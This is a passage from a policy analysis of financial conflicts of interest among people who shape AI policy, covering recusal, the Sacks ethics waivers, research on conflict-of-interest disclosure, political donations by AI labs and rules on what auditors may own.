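The Supreme Court took longer, but SCOTUSblog reported that it had adopted software to run automated recusal checks on its cases. The Court announced this in February 2026, a month after Justice Samuel Alito withdrew from an oil case only days before the argument because he owned shares in an oil and gas company (Guillén (2026), *Supreme Court steps up recusal checks after Alito near-miss*). In April a committee advanced a change to the rules on what companies must disclose in court, which should help judges spot their own conflicts (Bloomberg Government (2026), *Judicial Panel Advances Proposal on Judges’ Financial Recusals*).

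Nobody seems to have repeated the Journal's nationwide comparison since the new policy took effect, so it is unclear whether judges now miss fewer conflicts. The closest equivalent is an investigation published by The Nation in April 2026, which found that 12 of the 46 federal judges who had ruled in Louisiana's coastal damage lawsuits had investments in, or business connections to, petrochemical companies among the defendants. Nine of them had received nearly $1 million from those investments since 2013, though not all of it while they were handling the cases. Late paperwork would also hinder a new national audit, since only 49.6% of judges' annual reports were online by the August 2026 deadline, according to Fix the Court's *The Judiciary Posted Only Half of the Required Disclosures* (2026).

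Selling the shares would be simpler than recusal. According to Fix the Court (2026), Alito owned stakes in 28 companies at the end of 2025 and recused himself 34 times that year, 27 of them because of his shares. Chief Justice John Roberts, the only other justice with individual shares, holds stock in two companies and last recused himself over stock in 2021. The other seven own no individual shares, so they never have to recuse themselves for this reason.

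### Why AI policy is harder than a lawsuit

Recusal works reasonably well in an ordinary lawsuit because the parties are named, the case eventually ends, and a trial court has other judges who can take it. Alito's 27 stock recusals were a small fraction of the several thousand petitions that reach the Supreme Court each year, so he could still do nearly all of his job.

Recusal works less well when one ruling affects a whole industry. In September 2026, Alito withdrew from *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, a case about whether energy companies are liable for nuisance claims tied to climate change. Law professor Jonathan Turley argued in *Justice and Justices’ Investments Should Be Blind* (2026) that the case could have sweeping implications for the country. A justice with shares in an oil company that was not a party might lose just as much from the ruling as one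 with shares in Suncor. The simple ownership rule doesn't cover that justice, who would have to judge whether the outcome could "substantially" affect the shares. Also, no one replaces a Supreme Court justice who withdraws.

Most AI policy is more like *Suncor* than like a contract dispute. A limit on how much computing power a company may use to train a model would affect every leading lab and the firms that sell them chips and data centres. A ban on exporting chips would hurt some of these companies and perhaps help others. An official with $9 million of Anthropic shares who handled science policy in general could withdraw from AI work and still be useful, but one who worked only on AI would have almost nothing left to do.

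The federal statute makes recusal slightly easier, but not in a reassuring way, because it applies only to "particular matters". The phrase covers a rule aimed at one industry but not a broad policy aimed at a large and diverse group of people. A national plan to put AI into schools, hospitals and small businesses might fall outside it. An official with lab shares could then lawfully promote the plan, even though it might greatly increase the labs' revenue, while staying out of a minor rule on how labs report accidents.

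So an official hired to work on AI has to sell, start later or get a waiver. David Sacks sold some of his holdings and got two waivers.

### David Sacks

Donald Trump named Sacks, a venture capitalist, as his AI and crypto adviser in December 2024. Sacks was to be a special government employee, a status for people who work for the government no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. Fortune (2024) reported that the job did not require him to sell or publicly disclose his assets, but that conflict-of-interest rules would require him to recuse himself from some matters. The waivers removed much of that obligation.

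The White House issued Sacks's first waiver on March 5, 2025. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the memo as allowing him to work on "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". By then Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) lists what they kept, mainly shares in BitGo, which stores cryptocurrency for clients, and Lightning Labs, which develops software for Bitcoin. These shares made up about 2.5% and 1.1% of Sacks's total assets, respectively.

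The White House accepted that Sacks's work could affect the value of his investments. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), it reasoned that his remaining private crypto investments were too small to affect his integrity because they made up under 3.8% of his investment assets. But Sacks is a billionaire, and if his investments came to $1 billion, 3.8% would be $38 million. A 10% change in the value of that stake would be worth about $2.4 million to him after tax, nearly four times the loss in the base case.

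A fair argument for using percentages is that a billionaire probably minds losing $2.4 million less than the base-case holder minds losing $630,000. But a percentage test used alone lets richer officials keep larger stakes. Someone with $10 billion could keep $380 million of crypto and get the same result.

*David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) reports that a second waiver, in June 2025, covered his AI holdings. He had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and Craft kept the more than 400 investments mentioned in section 1. That number is less informative than critics suggest, because nearly every software company now has some tie to AI, and many of these firms buy AI models rather than build them. A rule that hurt Anthropic might have little effect on them, while cheaper models would help them. The public would learn much more from the dollar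 value of the stakes and which policies would change it.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. She compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance" because they amount to a promise not to prosecute. Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. Michigan Public reported that he also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. That claim goes further than the March memo, in which the White House said only that it had consulted the office and made the decision itself. Trump had fired the office's director a month before the memo.

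Sacks may well have made a real sacrifice. Some of what he sold probably rose in value afterwards, and stakes in private companies are hard to sell quickly. But a large sale doesn't make the remaining stake harmless. The White House could have published the dollar values, set a deadline for him to sell, or required him to pass his share of the profits on AI companies to his partners at Craft.

Democrats in Congress also questioned whether Sacks was still a temporary employee. In September 2025, Senator Warren and seven colleagues pointed out that if he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the 130-day limit on July 25. The limit matters because Congress gave special government employees looser rules on the understanding that they would soon leave. For instance, Sacks could keep drawing pay from Craft, which a regular official could not do. Craft, quoted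 in the letter from Warren's office, said he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NPR that his "bigger problem" with Sacks was judgement, not conflicts of interest. If Bannon is right that Sacks simply believes in a fast-growing industry with few rules, selling every share would not have changed Sacks's advice.

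Sacks left the post in March 2026, saying his time as a special government employee had ended (Reuters). He stayed in AI policy, becoming co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). In July, the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile, listed the defence company Anduril and the AI coding company Replit among Craft's investments and noted that Craft had exited BitGo. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him Trump's top adviser on AI. He told CBS that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

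Waivers are even harder to defend when a matter has named parties. Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (July 2026) relayed a report that the government had allowed a Securities and Exchange Commission investigator to hold stock in companies under investigation. An agency with many investigators can usually assign another one, while it is difficult to find a substitute for a president's AI adviser.

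### Withdrawing from part of the work

Some institutions ask people to withdraw from only the part of a project that involves their interests. Medical guideline panels often do this, because many of the leading experts on a disease have worked for companies that make treatments for it. *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients* (Gerhard-Herman, Gornik and colleagues, 2016) describes the rules two US heart associations used for a guideline on narrowed leg arteries. The chair and a majority of the writing committee had to have no relevant ties to industry. Members with ties could take part, but they could not vote on the sections their ties affected, and the associations also restricted their writing on those sections. Everyone disclosed ties going back to 12 months before the work began.

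A doctor paid by the maker of a blood-thinning drug could therefore vote on exercise programmes but not on blood thinners. The separation is imperfect, since a patient who improves through exercise may need fewer drugs or operations. Members may also judge a colleague's section leniently in the hope of the same treatment. Requiring a majority of members to have no financial ties helps with both problems, but there is no good evidence on how much section-by-section recusal changes the recommendations.

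This would be hard to copy for a panel writing safety standards for AI labs. One section might cover tests for hacking ability and another security against theft, but the same few companies would have to pay for both. A member with Anthropic shares would have a financial interest in nearly every section. The rule about the chair and the majority is the part worth copying, because it works however the subject is divided.

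Apollo Research divides its work by company instead, keeping staff away from any lab in which they have a financial interest (see section 6). This suits evaluation because each project, like a lawsuit, has a named subject, and the organisation can assign someone else.

Such a rule should also cover competitors. Suppose an evaluator owns $2 million of Anthropic shares and works only on OpenAI's models. A report that delays an OpenAI release by three months could send customers to Anthropic. If that raised Anthropic's value by 2%, the evaluator would gain $25,200 after tax. Staff who design tests for every lab's models could also make those tests easier or harder without working on any one lab's evaluation. An evaluator with a large stake in any leading lab should probably stay out of all such work until they sell it.

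### Holden Karnofsky and a spouse's shares

In 2023, when Karnofsky was still at Open Philanthropy and was considering work on AI safety standards, he wrote that his wife, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, had made a pledge, not legally binding, to give 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, but had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity. He said he often opened meetings by mentioning the conflict. He also said he might advise without formal powers or leave the area altogether.

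He moved out of grantmaking in 2024, partly because he thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions. His new policy job gave him no authority over grants, so he was in effect recused from all of them rather than case by case. That was probably the right choice, because almost any AI policy grant could affect the labs.

A reader replied that the conflict seemed more alarming in national policy, and guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development. Karnofsky answered that his wife was not planning to sell all her shares. He wrote that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights, so selling or donating all of them could affect how Anthropic was run. He also thought a sale would make little difference while they were married, a claim that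 section 1 disputes.

The point about voting was reasonable at the time but is much weaker now, because the founders' special share would preserve much of her influence if she sold her other shares (see section 3). The argument about whose decision it was would not help a federal official, because the law attributes a spouse's shares to the official no matter who makes the decisions about them.

Karnofsky's better defence was his belief that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares, if it affected them at all. He had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. Advice that goes against the adviser's financial interest deserves extra weight (see section 2), but it is often unclear whether a policy would raise or lower the value of a stake. For example, Karnofsky had worked on voluntary standards, which can make a lab slow down but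 can also persuade a government that it doesn't need to pass a law.

He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, in a technical role reporting to the chief science officer (Mathews and Goldman 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*). The job again involved him in decisions that directly affected the company's value. Nobody could expect him to recuse himself from Anthropic's affairs while working there, and most of his colleagues also hold shares. In 2026 he led a revision of the policy that requires outside reviewers, and he would not qualify as one himself (see section 6).

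### Influence outside the decision

An official who never breaks a recusal can still affect what happens, most importantly by setting the agenda. Officials recuse themselves from matters, and a matter doesn't exist until someone proposes it. Suppose the head of an AI office with the base-case stake fills the year's work plan with research grants and international conferences, which makes it 20 percentage points less likely that anyone drafts the rule. That choice is worth 20% of $630,000, or $126,000, to the official, and the conflict would not appear in any file or meeting. Another senior person should therefore approve the work plan, including the list of proposals the office turned down.

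Choosing staff has a similar effect. An official can hire people who distrust regulation, withdraw from every later decision, and still expect to like the results. The staff will also know or guess what the official wants.

Informal advice is harder to control. On May 21, 2026, Trump postponed an executive order on AI after Sacks, who had left his White House post two months earlier, raised the industry's concerns about it. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) described this as a last-minute intervention amid complaints from some tech companies. The order may have had real faults, and presidents are free to consult whomever they like. But the federal statute restricts what people do as government employees, so it is poorly suited to calls from a trusted friend. An official who receives such a call can at least ask what the caller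 owns and record the answer.

Recusal can also leave the remaining decision-makers worse informed. The former Anthropic employee may know more than anyone else at the agency about how labs test their models. The agency could ask the official factual questions in writing, keep the answers on file and have someone without shares check them. It could then use some of the official's expertise without letting them recommend a policy. The ethics office would have to approve this beforehand, because giving advice can count as taking part in the decision.

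None of this helps much with the bias in belief described in section 1, which the official brings to every conversation that doesn't count as a particular matter. The problem is harder for policy advocates, because their whole job is persuading people and they have no decision to hand to someone else. An advocate whose shares are locked up can stop writing about the labs until the shares are sold, or keep writing and disclose the shares to readers.

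## Disclosure, and how an outsider can check an arrangement

Disclosure doesn't change the stake, so an advocate who tells readers about $10 million of lab shares still loses $630,000 if a rule lowers the lab's value by 10%. Disclosure is meant to let the audience discount what they hear. This works only if the audience knows roughly how much to discount and the advocate keeps giving the same advice as before. Experiments give reasons to doubt that either condition holds.

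### What happens when advisers disclose

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students, acting as advisers, examined each jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Guessers earned more when their guesses were accurate. So did some advisers, but others earned more when the guesses were too high. In one version of the experiment, guessers saw a note in large type disclosing this conflict. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages for the 147 students.

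| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only $2.47, an increase that could be due to chance. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, but individual guesses got worse. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice pulled the average up towards the truth.

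A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each guesser kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and the advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who disclosed it suggested $255,000. Guessers discounted the advice by about $14,000 more after disclosure, which was not enough to offset the $19,000 rise in the advice. The guessers' earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 a round.

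*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined two explanations for why disclosure can make advice more biased. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, or they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. A later repeat of the house experiment again found that disclosure made advice more biased. It found little effect on the guesses, although guessers earned less with disclosure when the researcher combined the two sets of results. The evidence that disclosure biases advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms listeners.

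Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired 240 people recruited in Pittsburgh. One person in each pair chose between two prize draws with advice from the other. Nearly everyone in a pilot test had preferred the same draw. Most advisers would get a draw of their own only if the chooser took the worse one. When these advisers hid the conflict, 42% of choosers took the worse draw. When they disclosed it, 76% did, even though choosers trusted the advice less. Choosers had come to see the recommendation as a request for a favour, which was harder to refuse with the adviser present.

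The pressure to follow advice was weaker when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. Someone reading a policy paper at home is therefore fairly safe from this pressure, but an official is exposed to it when a former colleague says over coffee, "I should mention that I own Anthropic stock". In *Insinuation Anxiety*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found a related worry, that rejecting advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation. This worry is probably common in AI policy, a small field where many people know one another. It would help if the official's ethics officer passed on the disclosure before the meeting and the official waited until afterwards to decide.

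Some experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias, particularly when advisers can build a reputation or listeners can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain has earlier findings of his own to defend, but the reply seems right for AI policy, where a forecast about licensing rules may never prove clearly false. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy added reputation to the coin-jar experiment and concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse.

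Disclosure may harm honest advisers too. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments on advisers who gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict of interest. The paper calls the harm to their relationship with the listener a "disclosure penalty".

The most encouraging evidence for disclosure comes from advisers who could give up the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, first confirmed that disclosure backfired when advisers could not avoid a conflict. They then let advisers choose between a conflicted payment scheme and one that rewarded accuracy. The share choosing the conflicted scheme fell from 63% without disclosure to 33% when advisers knew they would have to disclose the conflict, and the share of listeners who got the right answer rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, voluntary disclosure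 worked about as well as mandatory disclosure, but listeners were told when an adviser had chosen not to disclose.

Most of the benefit of a disclosure rule may therefore come from persuading people to sell before anyone reads a disclosure. That makes the rule more useful for an Anthropic employee whose shares come out of the lock-up in spring 2027 than for one who can't sell yet.

### Missing disclosures

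People often fail to disclose financial ties, and outsiders rarely have an independent record to check their disclosures against. Denmark is an exception, because doctors there need official permission to work for drug companies and their names go on a public register. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues, 2013) compared the register with 45 treatment guidelines. Of the 254 doctors who wrote them, 135 (53%) had ties to a drug company, but only one guideline disclosed any.

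This may be due more to the medical societies than to the doctors. Six of the 14 societies had manuals for writing guidelines, and none of the manuals included a policy on conflicts of interest. Many authors may never have had to fill in a disclosure form.

Policies don't guarantee disclosure. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Campsall, Colizza and colleagues, 2016) studied 290 guidelines from 95 medical organisations, mostly US or international ones. About half the guidelines (51%) had a statement on committee members' financial ties. At least 63% of the organisations took money from drug or device companies, but only four guidelines (1%) disclosed this. The guidelines were therefore much less likely to disclose an organisation's funding than to report on its committee members' ties, and the same is probably true of think tanks that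 depend on money from AI labs.

Campsall and colleagues also asked the organisations about their rules, and 41 said that most members of a guideline committee must be free of conflicts. Yet 25 of these had published a guideline in 2012 whose disclosures showed that most members had ties. Some may have adopted the rule after publishing, since the survey took place in 2013 and 2014. But only a quarter of the organisations that described their policies had a procedure for dealing with violations.

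Other fields have similar gaps in disclosure. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* covered 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight, and found that 13 had authors with undisclosed conflicts of interest.

### What US law makes people report

The duty to report shares depends on a person's job, and most people who influence AI policy have no such duty.

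| Person | Shares they must report | Trades they must report | Can the public see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior executive branch officials and members of Congress | yes, in bands of value | those above $1,000, within 45 days | yes, sometimes only on request |
| Federal judges | yes, in bands of value | those above $1,000, within 45 days | yes, online |
| Many less senior federal staff | yes, without values | none | no |
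| Registered lobbyists | none | none | clients, issues and spending only |
| Think-tank staff, writers and nonprofit evaluators | none | none | nothing to see |

The bands are wide. The base-case holder's $10 million falls in the band from $5 million to $25 million, so an outsider could work out only that a 10% fall would cost the holder between $315,000 and $1.58 million. That is still more informative than the percentages in the Sacks waivers (see section 7). Shares that belong only to a spouse are harder to judge because their top band is "over $1,000,000", so a spouse with $2 million of Anthropic shares would look the same as one with a founder's $20 billion.

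The Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act of 2022 requires judges to report trades and the courts to post judges' reports in a searchable online database within 90 days of filing. The courts have been slow to post them, as section 7 describes. Annual reports also go out of date quickly. For example, an official's report in May 2027 will cover 2026, when most Anthropic staff could sell only a small part of their holdings.

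Think tanks and advocates face much weaker disclosure rules. An expert from a nonprofit who testifies to a House committee must disclose related federal grants and foreign government payments, and any role at an organisation with an interest in the subject. The expert does not have to disclose personal shares, even if they are worth $10 million. The nonprofit's tax return is public, but the nonprofit can withhold its donors' names.

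Outsiders can sometimes find those donors in the funders' tax returns. A private foundation has to list its grants and investments, so its return can show both the think tank it funded and the lab shares it held at the end of the year. This method fails for donor-advised funds, because their grants appear under the sponsor's name. It is also slow, since a return for 2026 may not appear until November 2027.

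### Political money: two groups and their donors

Campaign finance law requires more disclosure than any of these rules, at least for some groups. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it stays independent of the candidates, and it must name its donors. A 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation can usually keep its donors secret, but election work can't be its main activity. Groups often use the two together.

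Leading the Future, an industry-backed super PAC network, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in OpenAI. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that backs AI safeguards, formed later to oppose it and works with three super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending on the 2026 congressional primaries at $50.7 million. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores of New York.

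The filings revealed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given $1 million to a super PAC that supports regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). They do not show what such a donor stands to gain or lose. A founder with $20 billion of shares, the average among the founders, would gain $126 million after tax from a policy that raised Anthropic's value by 1%. A $1 million gift would pay for itself if it made that policy just 0.8 percentage points more likely. The filing would look the same if the policy lowered the company's value by 1%, in which case the founder would be spending $1 million to make a $126 million loss more likely.

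Public First Action has hidden more of its donors. By spring 2026 it had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs from people it would not name, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Six others gave directly to the super PACs, so their names are public. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic.

The $5.5 million did not come from Anthropic, which had given Public First Action $20 million on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections. Neither organization mentioned the condition at first, and many news outlets assumed the gift would pay for campaigning. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed the condition only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government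 contractors. Anthropic stated the restriction when it announced another $20 million in July 2026.

Even restricted money can help a group's election work. If a 501(c)(4) has to keep such work below half its spending, each dollar that Anthropic gives for public education lets the group spend almost another dollar from other donors on elections. Public education and election work are also hard to tell apart. In one advertisement, Public First Action told viewers that New Jersey "needs leaders like" a particular congressman, without telling them how to vote.

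Leading the Future has named all the donors to its super PACs, but it also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that does not name its donors. Brockman gives in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the elections. That distinction matters little for judging incentives, because his OpenAI shares gain or lose value whether the money comes from him or the company.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic and OpenAI alike as companies buying political influence, and counts more than $180 million from AI developers and a few prominent executives and investors. Public First sees itself as the industry's opponent. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called the loss "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Both descriptions are partly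 right, because Public First's network and the one it opposes disagree about regulation, but a lab or its executives have paid for part of each.

### Speaking against a disclosed stake

Disclosure is most useful to speakers who argue against their own financial interest, because listeners can't credit them for doing so unless they know about the stake. Anthropic (2026) made this kind of argument when it announced its first gift to Public First Action, saying that the policies it supported were not for its own benefit and would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

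Outsiders often can't tell which policies would hurt a lab. Anthropic wants independent testing of powerful models and government power to block dangerous ones, which would cost it money and could delay its releases. It also wants tighter controls on chip exports and action against rivals who copy its models by training on their answers, which would probably help it. Even the testing rules could help if competitors found them harder to meet. Anthropic replies that the rules should apply only to companies with the most powerful models. That answers the charge that it wants to burden small firms, but the rules could still burden OpenAI or Google more than Anthropic.

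The example from section 2 shows how much this uncertainty matters. In that example, a tie multiplies the odds of endorsement by 4.97 when a proposal helps the adviser's lab. Here we also assume that the tie divides those odds by 4.97 when a proposal hurts the lab.

| What the listener knows | Good proposals endorsed | Bad proposals endorsed | How many times likelier an endorsement is for a good proposal |
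|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser has no tie | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| The proposal helps the adviser's lab | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| The proposal hurts the adviser's lab | 45% | 5% | about 9 |
| It is equally likely to help or hurt | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |

If listeners can't tell whether a proposal would help or hurt the shareholder financially, the shareholder's support is worth much less than a neutral expert's, even when the proposal would cost the shareholder money.

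Before arguing for a policy, a speaker can reduce the uncertainty by saying whether it would raise or lower the value of their stake, and by roughly how much. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, outsiders can also look at how the price moves when a government announces such a policy. One day's movement is weak evidence, because the price can fall 10% in two days without any new rule, but several announcements that moved it in the same direction would be stronger evidence.

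### Documents that would prove an arrangement

Saying "I've dealt with it" costs nothing, so an outsider should ask for a document. The table lists the most useful ones.

| Arrangement | Proof | Who can see it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | a broker's statement showing no lab shares, and one from the employer showing no options or unvested awards | the holder; for senior officials, the public can see reports of trades | a spouse's shares, holdings through funds, and shares bought back the next day |
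| Blind trust | the trust agreement, and the trustee's notice that it has sold all the original shares | the public for certified federal trusts; otherwise whoever the owner shows | private calls to the trustee, and anything the trustee bought later |
| Donor-advised fund | the sponsor's letter confirming that it received the shares and has sold them all | the donor and the sponsor, whose tax return gives only totals | matching shares that arrive later, and colleagues' gifts to the same causes |
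| Foundation | the tax return listing its investments and grants, and the rules on who votes and sells its shares | anyone can see a private foundation's return; the rules are often private | sales or purchases since the end of the tax year, and informal influence by the donor |
| Recusal | a signed list of matters to avoid, and a log of who handled each one | the ethics office; the public can see some officials' ethics agreements but rarely a log | informal advice, choice of staff, and proposals that nobody drafted |
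| Funding rule | the written policy, and a full list of donors with amounts | anyone, if the group publishes them | the donors' own lab shares, money from pooled funds, and free computing or model access |

Two of these gaps are easy to close. A statement about a sale should cover the whole household, and the holder should renew it every year. An accountant could check the brokerage accounts and publish one sentence confirming that the household held no lab shares, options or unvested awards on a given date. This would keep the rest of the family's finances private. The accountant would still rely on the holder to name every account, so a determined liar could leave one out. But much of the failure that the medical and judicial audits found seems to have come from carelessness and missing rules rather than lies.

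A group's funding rule is harder to check, because the group may not apply it, however strict it is. METR and Apollo Research have published their rules (see section 6). A donor list would help outsiders check whether a group follows its rule, and it could identify donors who hold lab shares or work at a lab. Some donors would object to losing their privacy. An evaluator could reasonably turn down their money, but a charity that trains students has less need to.

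People who can't sell yet should at least say how large the stake is and when it will end. "I have a financial interest in an AI company" could describe ten shares or ten million. An advocate might instead write: "My household owns between $5 million and $10 million of Anthropic shares. We will sell all of them by June 30, 2027, and I will publish the broker's confirmation." Readers could check in July 2027 whether the advocate had published it.

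### Who will audit the auditors?

The same question will soon arise for the AI labs' outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have until December 31 to hire outside auditors under a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026. No rule on what those auditors may own seems to be public yet.

Financial auditing has had such a rule for decades. Under US securities regulations, an accountant who audits a listed company can't own any of its shares, and neither can the accountant's spouse or dependants. Unless the accord's auditors face a similar rule, someone who owns $10 million of Anthropic's shares could audit its safety controls but not its revenue. The companies could fix this by adding a sentence to each audit contract. It would be better if the ban also covered shares in competing labs (see section 7). The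 auditors would still have a reason to please the company that pays them, which was the problem with the pollution auditors in Gujarat (see section 6).

The main AI bills before Congress could provide firmer rules, at least for government staff. Transformer's December survey of these bills describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and the SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Federal employees who did this work would come under the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, but its exemption for small holdings (see section 7) would let evaluators own up to $15,000 of shares in the company they were testing. A regulator this specialised could reasonably ban such holdings altogether.

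Private evaluators are more likely to be left out, because that statute does not generally cover a contractor's staff. They would need a separate rule in the final law or in their contracts. Licensing would be a natural way to impose one, since a regulator could refuse a licence to anyone with lab shares. But evaluators would not need a licence under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October.
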